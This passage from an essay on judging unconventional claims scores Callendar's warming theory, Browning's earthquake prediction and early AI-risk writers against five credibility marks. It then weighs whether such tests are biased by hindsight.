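The table applies the five marks to Callendar's theory of warming, Browning's earthquake prediction and the writers who feared AI, using what people could have known at the time.

| Mark | Callendar, 1938 | Browning, 1990 | AI-risk writers, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts adjacent fields' findings | Partly | No | Yes |
| Answers specialists' objections | Partly | No | Partly |
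| Says what would refute the claim | Yes | Yes | No |
| Admits errors | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Others agree independently | Yes | No | Partly |

Callendar used accepted physics but contradicted what most meteorologists believed about carbon dioxide. In the discussion printed with his paper, he agreed that the atmosphere was more complicated than his calculation, but argued that anything that slowed the escape of heat should cause some warming. Arrhenius and Hulburt had reached similar conclusions through their own calculations. Callendar also gave a rate of warming that others could check. But the world stopped warming for about three decades after the 1940s, so a reader who applied that check strictly might have rejected a correct theory.

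Browning stated what would refute him more clearly than Callendar did, since he named a place, a magnitude and a date. But he gave the earthquake only a 50 percent chance, so a week without one couldn't fully refute him. He gets a "no" on the first two marks because he kept to his tidal theory against the seismologists' evidence, and on the fourth because he took credit for predicting the San Francisco earthquake. David Stewart's support was weak evidence because Stewart had also promoted a psychic, so he might well have endorsed Browning whether or not Browning was right.

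The AI writers contradicted no established result in computer science, though they gave the field's slow progress less weight than most AI researchers did. Yudkowsky had admitted that his early effort to hasten advanced AI was a large error. He and Bostrom had both answered critics, but few AI specialists had published objections. Wiener had separately come to a related fear. Turing and Good were less independent of each other, since they had worked together during the Second World War, and by 2010 the active writers all read one another. Their weakest point was that they named no observation that could have proved them wrong within the next few years.

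For a rough score, suppose each "yes" triples the odds, each "no" divides them by three, and the other answers leave them unchanged. Starting from 1 in 100, Callendar reaches about 8 percent, the AI writers about 3 percent, and Browning about 1 in 2,700. These figures treat the marks as independent, and one disputed answer can change them a lot. A meteorologist in 1938 would probably have given Callendar a "no" on the first mark, putting him at 3 percent too. The score separates Browning from the others, but it doesn't justify believing any of them.

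Seismologists could test Browning's argument directly, so they didn't need the marks to judge him. The marks are most useful when nobody can yet test an argument directly.

### Whether the tests were fitted to known outcomes

A critic can say that these tests work only because the people who devised them already knew who was right. Clarke and Eddy are open to this objection because they say in the Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that they developed their template from past case studies, and most of the cases in their book are warnings that came true. Gardner, by contrast, collected mainly cranks. As with training in an adjacent field, we need to know how many cranks have a mark as well as how many pioneers do.

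A long list of traits also makes chance patterns likely. Suppose someone checks six pioneers for 24 unrelated traits, each found in half of all people and none connected to being right. On average, two or three of the traits will appear in at least five of the six pioneers, and the chance that at least one will is about 94 percent.

Bayesian Investor's *Book Review* tried the 24 factors on warnings about Bernard Madoff, the financier who ran an enormous fraud. The warnings were correct, but the factors would have given them fairly low priority. Other warnings, such as those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, got only a firm "maybe." The reviewer, who picks stocks for a living, also doubted that the book's example of an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008 was anything special. Thousands of equally competent people issue warnings about companies, and he ignores most of these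 warnings because it is so hard to tell which are right.

The same objection applies to the five marks, since anyone choosing them now knows how Callendar's and Browning's claims turned out. The marks have some support apart from these cases, because a person who answers specialists and corrects errors has more chances to discover that he is wrong. But this doesn't show whether a mark is eight times as common among pioneers as among cranks or only slightly more common. Cranks can also learn to display the marks once they know what others look for. Admitting a trivial mistake is easy, so an outsider should give more weight to an admission that made the claimant lose money or supporters, or give up a central part of the theory.

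Researchers who drew a random sample of old warnings to find a base rate could also use the sample to test the marks, by having people score each claimant on them without knowing the outcome. They would have to leave out the famous cases, because anyone who recognized Callendar's theory would already know he was right.
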